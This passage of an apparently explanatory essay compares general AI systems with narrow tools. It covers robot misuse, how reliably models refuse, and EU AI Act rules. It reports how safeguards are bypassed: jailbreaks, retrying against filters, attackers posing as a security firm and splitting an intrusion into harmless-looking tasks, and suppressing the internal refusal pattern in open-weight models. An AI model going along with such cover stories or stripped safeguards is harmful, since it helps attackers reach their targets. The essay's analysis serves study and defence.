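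The number of combinations to test grows quickly as a robot gains skills. A robot with one skill that works in 50 contexts has 50 combinations of skill and context to test. With 200 skills, it has 10,000. If it uses two skills in a row and their order matters, it has $200\times200\times50$, or two million, which would take about five and a half years to test at 1,000 a day. Many of these combinations would be obviously harmless, but someone would still have to identify them.

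Sinha and colleagues describe a range of misuse, from a user who tries a mildly unsafe request to see whether the robot will comply to an attacker who plans to injure someone. In between are ordinary users who accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour by asking for something in a way the designers did not anticipate. For example, if someone asks for a warm blanket as quickly as possible, the robot might drape one over the heater and start a fire. Training it to refuse malicious requests would not prevent this, because the user has no bad purpose. The robot needs common-sense knowledge of heaters and blankets, of the kind McCarthy argued for.

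The paper also suggests that the safeguards may have to be general. A filter that only checks for collisions won't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a poisonous gas. Hardware can also help, since a robot with soft, weak arms can't injure people much when its software fails. This is a physical version of least privilege, but weak arms would also prevent the robot from lifting a patient.

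Single-purpose robots can have these problems too. In 2020 a Roomba vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet, and the pictures later appeared online. The robot needed a camera to navigate around furniture, and that camera was enough to threaten her privacy.

### How reliably models refuse

A general system defends against deliberate misuse mainly by refusing requests. This depends on recognising a request's purpose, and the user controls most of the information the system has about it. If the border official from the first example pasted in the asylum seeker's statement and asked only for a translation, a general model would translate it just as the narrow tool did.

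AI agents have not reliably refused harmful requests, even when the purpose is plain. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues gave agents harmful tasks, such as fraud and harassment. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 49% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%. When the researchers added a jailbreak, in this case a standard passage of text designed to get around refusals, the rates fell to 14% and 17%.

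Companies have since added separate filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. They cut the success rate of its test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat a version of the system, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed more than seven hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

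A low success rate per attempt gives less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be $1-0.956^{50}$, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that notices repeated failures can close the account before one succeeds. Refusals are therefore much more useful when someone is watching for repeated attempts.

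An attacker can also hide the purpose of a request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's broad knowledge didn't help it refuse, because the story was plausible. Anthropic detected the campaign by looking at activity across many requests.

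A narrow tool can't be persuaded in this way. The face-matching program would not write a threatening letter for anyone, whatever they told it. But it would run every search within its one task, while a general system would refuse at least some harmful requests. If a general system refuses a share $r$ of them, it carries out fewer than a narrow tool only as long as it receives less than

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

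times as many. At a refusal rate of 95%, the limit is 20 times as many, and at 50% it is only twice as many. The wider use that increased expected harm in the hundred-jobs example matters here too, because a system that can do anything may easily attract 20 times as many harmful requests as a tool that only matches faces.

Refusals also keep useful information from honest users. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal probably wants to prevent an overdose. A model that refuses more of these questions is harder to misuse by pretending to be a nurse, but it is also less useful to nurses.

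The protection is weakest for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run privately. The user can then remove any separate filter, and no company is watching for repeated attempts. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each one depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Safeguards can also fail without such changes. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks on software.

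### Removing the ability instead

If users can remove an open model's refusals, the developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability at all. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage, where a model learns by trial and error. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

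The company then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The version trained on the security material succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version in 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still break into most of its targets.

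Removing the security material made little difference compared with the overall gain from the previous model. That model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained when Moonshot removed the material. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same understanding as finding it to fix it, so a model that learns to program well will also learn a good deal about attacking programs.

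The earlier model had seemed to show that a general model could have a large gap in its abilities. TechInformed reports that in the government tests, K3 didn't gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, which would have contained little about advanced hacking because Claude blocks such questions. A US official has accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model in this way. On Moonshot's own test, the gap mostly closed within one version, even without the security material.

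Moonshot's experiment did not fully test removal, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about security. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried a more thorough method in 2025 by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data before training small models from the beginning. The models still had little knowledge of the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and they did as well as before on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the request.

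Biological facts are probably easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than hacking is from programming. A developer can therefore narrow a general model by removing an unwanted ability that depends on particular facts, but will find it much harder to remove one that is an ordinary skill used for a bad purpose. Even successful removal can't protect against uses that the developer didn't foresee.

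Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aimed to avoid releasing an open model that went beyond the most advanced hacking ability already available. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody checks. Both points are reasonable, but publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Moonshot planned to do so by 4 November, and once people have downloaded the weights, a developer is much less able to see how they use their copies or to update the safeguards.

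### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act tries to deal with unforeseen uses by making companies state what their systems are for. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as any use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both.

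The concepts of intended purpose and foreseeable use suit narrow tools well. The maker of a program that matches licence photos can state its purpose in a sentence, and could predict that the police would want to use it. For a general assistant, almost every use is foreseeable in the sense that somebody will try it, so the concept of foreseeable use gives the provider little help in deciding what to test.

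The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summary, updated by its research service in October 2026, describes the law as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks that could affect society widely. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

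| Rules | What brings a system under them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | A forbidden use, such as collecting face pictures indiscriminately to build a database | Mostly since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The model's range and capability | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | An intended purpose on the list, such as sorting job applications | From December 2027 |
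| High-risk AI in regulated products | A safety role in a product such as a surgical robot | From August 2028 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and they blame lobbying by companies that make large models. They compare the Act to a medical law giving general practitioners more freedom than eye surgeons to operate on eyes.

Suppose one company sells a program that sorts job applications and another sells a general assistant. The sorting program counts as high-risk under the Act because hiring is on its list. But a recruiter can paste 200 applications into the assistant and ask for the best ten. If the rules did not cover the assistant, the complaint would be justified, because the assistant would be doing the same job with fewer checks.

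The reply is that the Act regulates the use, whichever AI system performs it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of the gap. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Sorting job applications is plainly such a use.

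If the assistant's provider does exclude hiring, responsibility can pass to the recruiter's employer. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that an organisation may take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer may not be the party best able to make the use safe, because it did not build the model and can't inspect it. Under the Act, the original provider normally has to give the new one the technical information it needs, unless the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

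The reply also depends on guidelines that were still a draft in June 2026. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* points out that they aren't legally binding, although supervisory authorities will take them into account. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding in any case, and that the 2026 amendment gained time without solving the problem.

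For now, the delay has partly reversed the imbalance that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe. In December 2026, the developer of a large general model already has duties the Commission can enforce, while the high-risk rules won't apply to the company with the sorting program for another year. Other laws, such as those against hiring discrimination, apply to both.

Some specialised tools may also face too little regulation under the Act. The Act does not list drug design as a high-risk use, and it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A program like the one from 2022 could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, because nobody intends it to design poisons.
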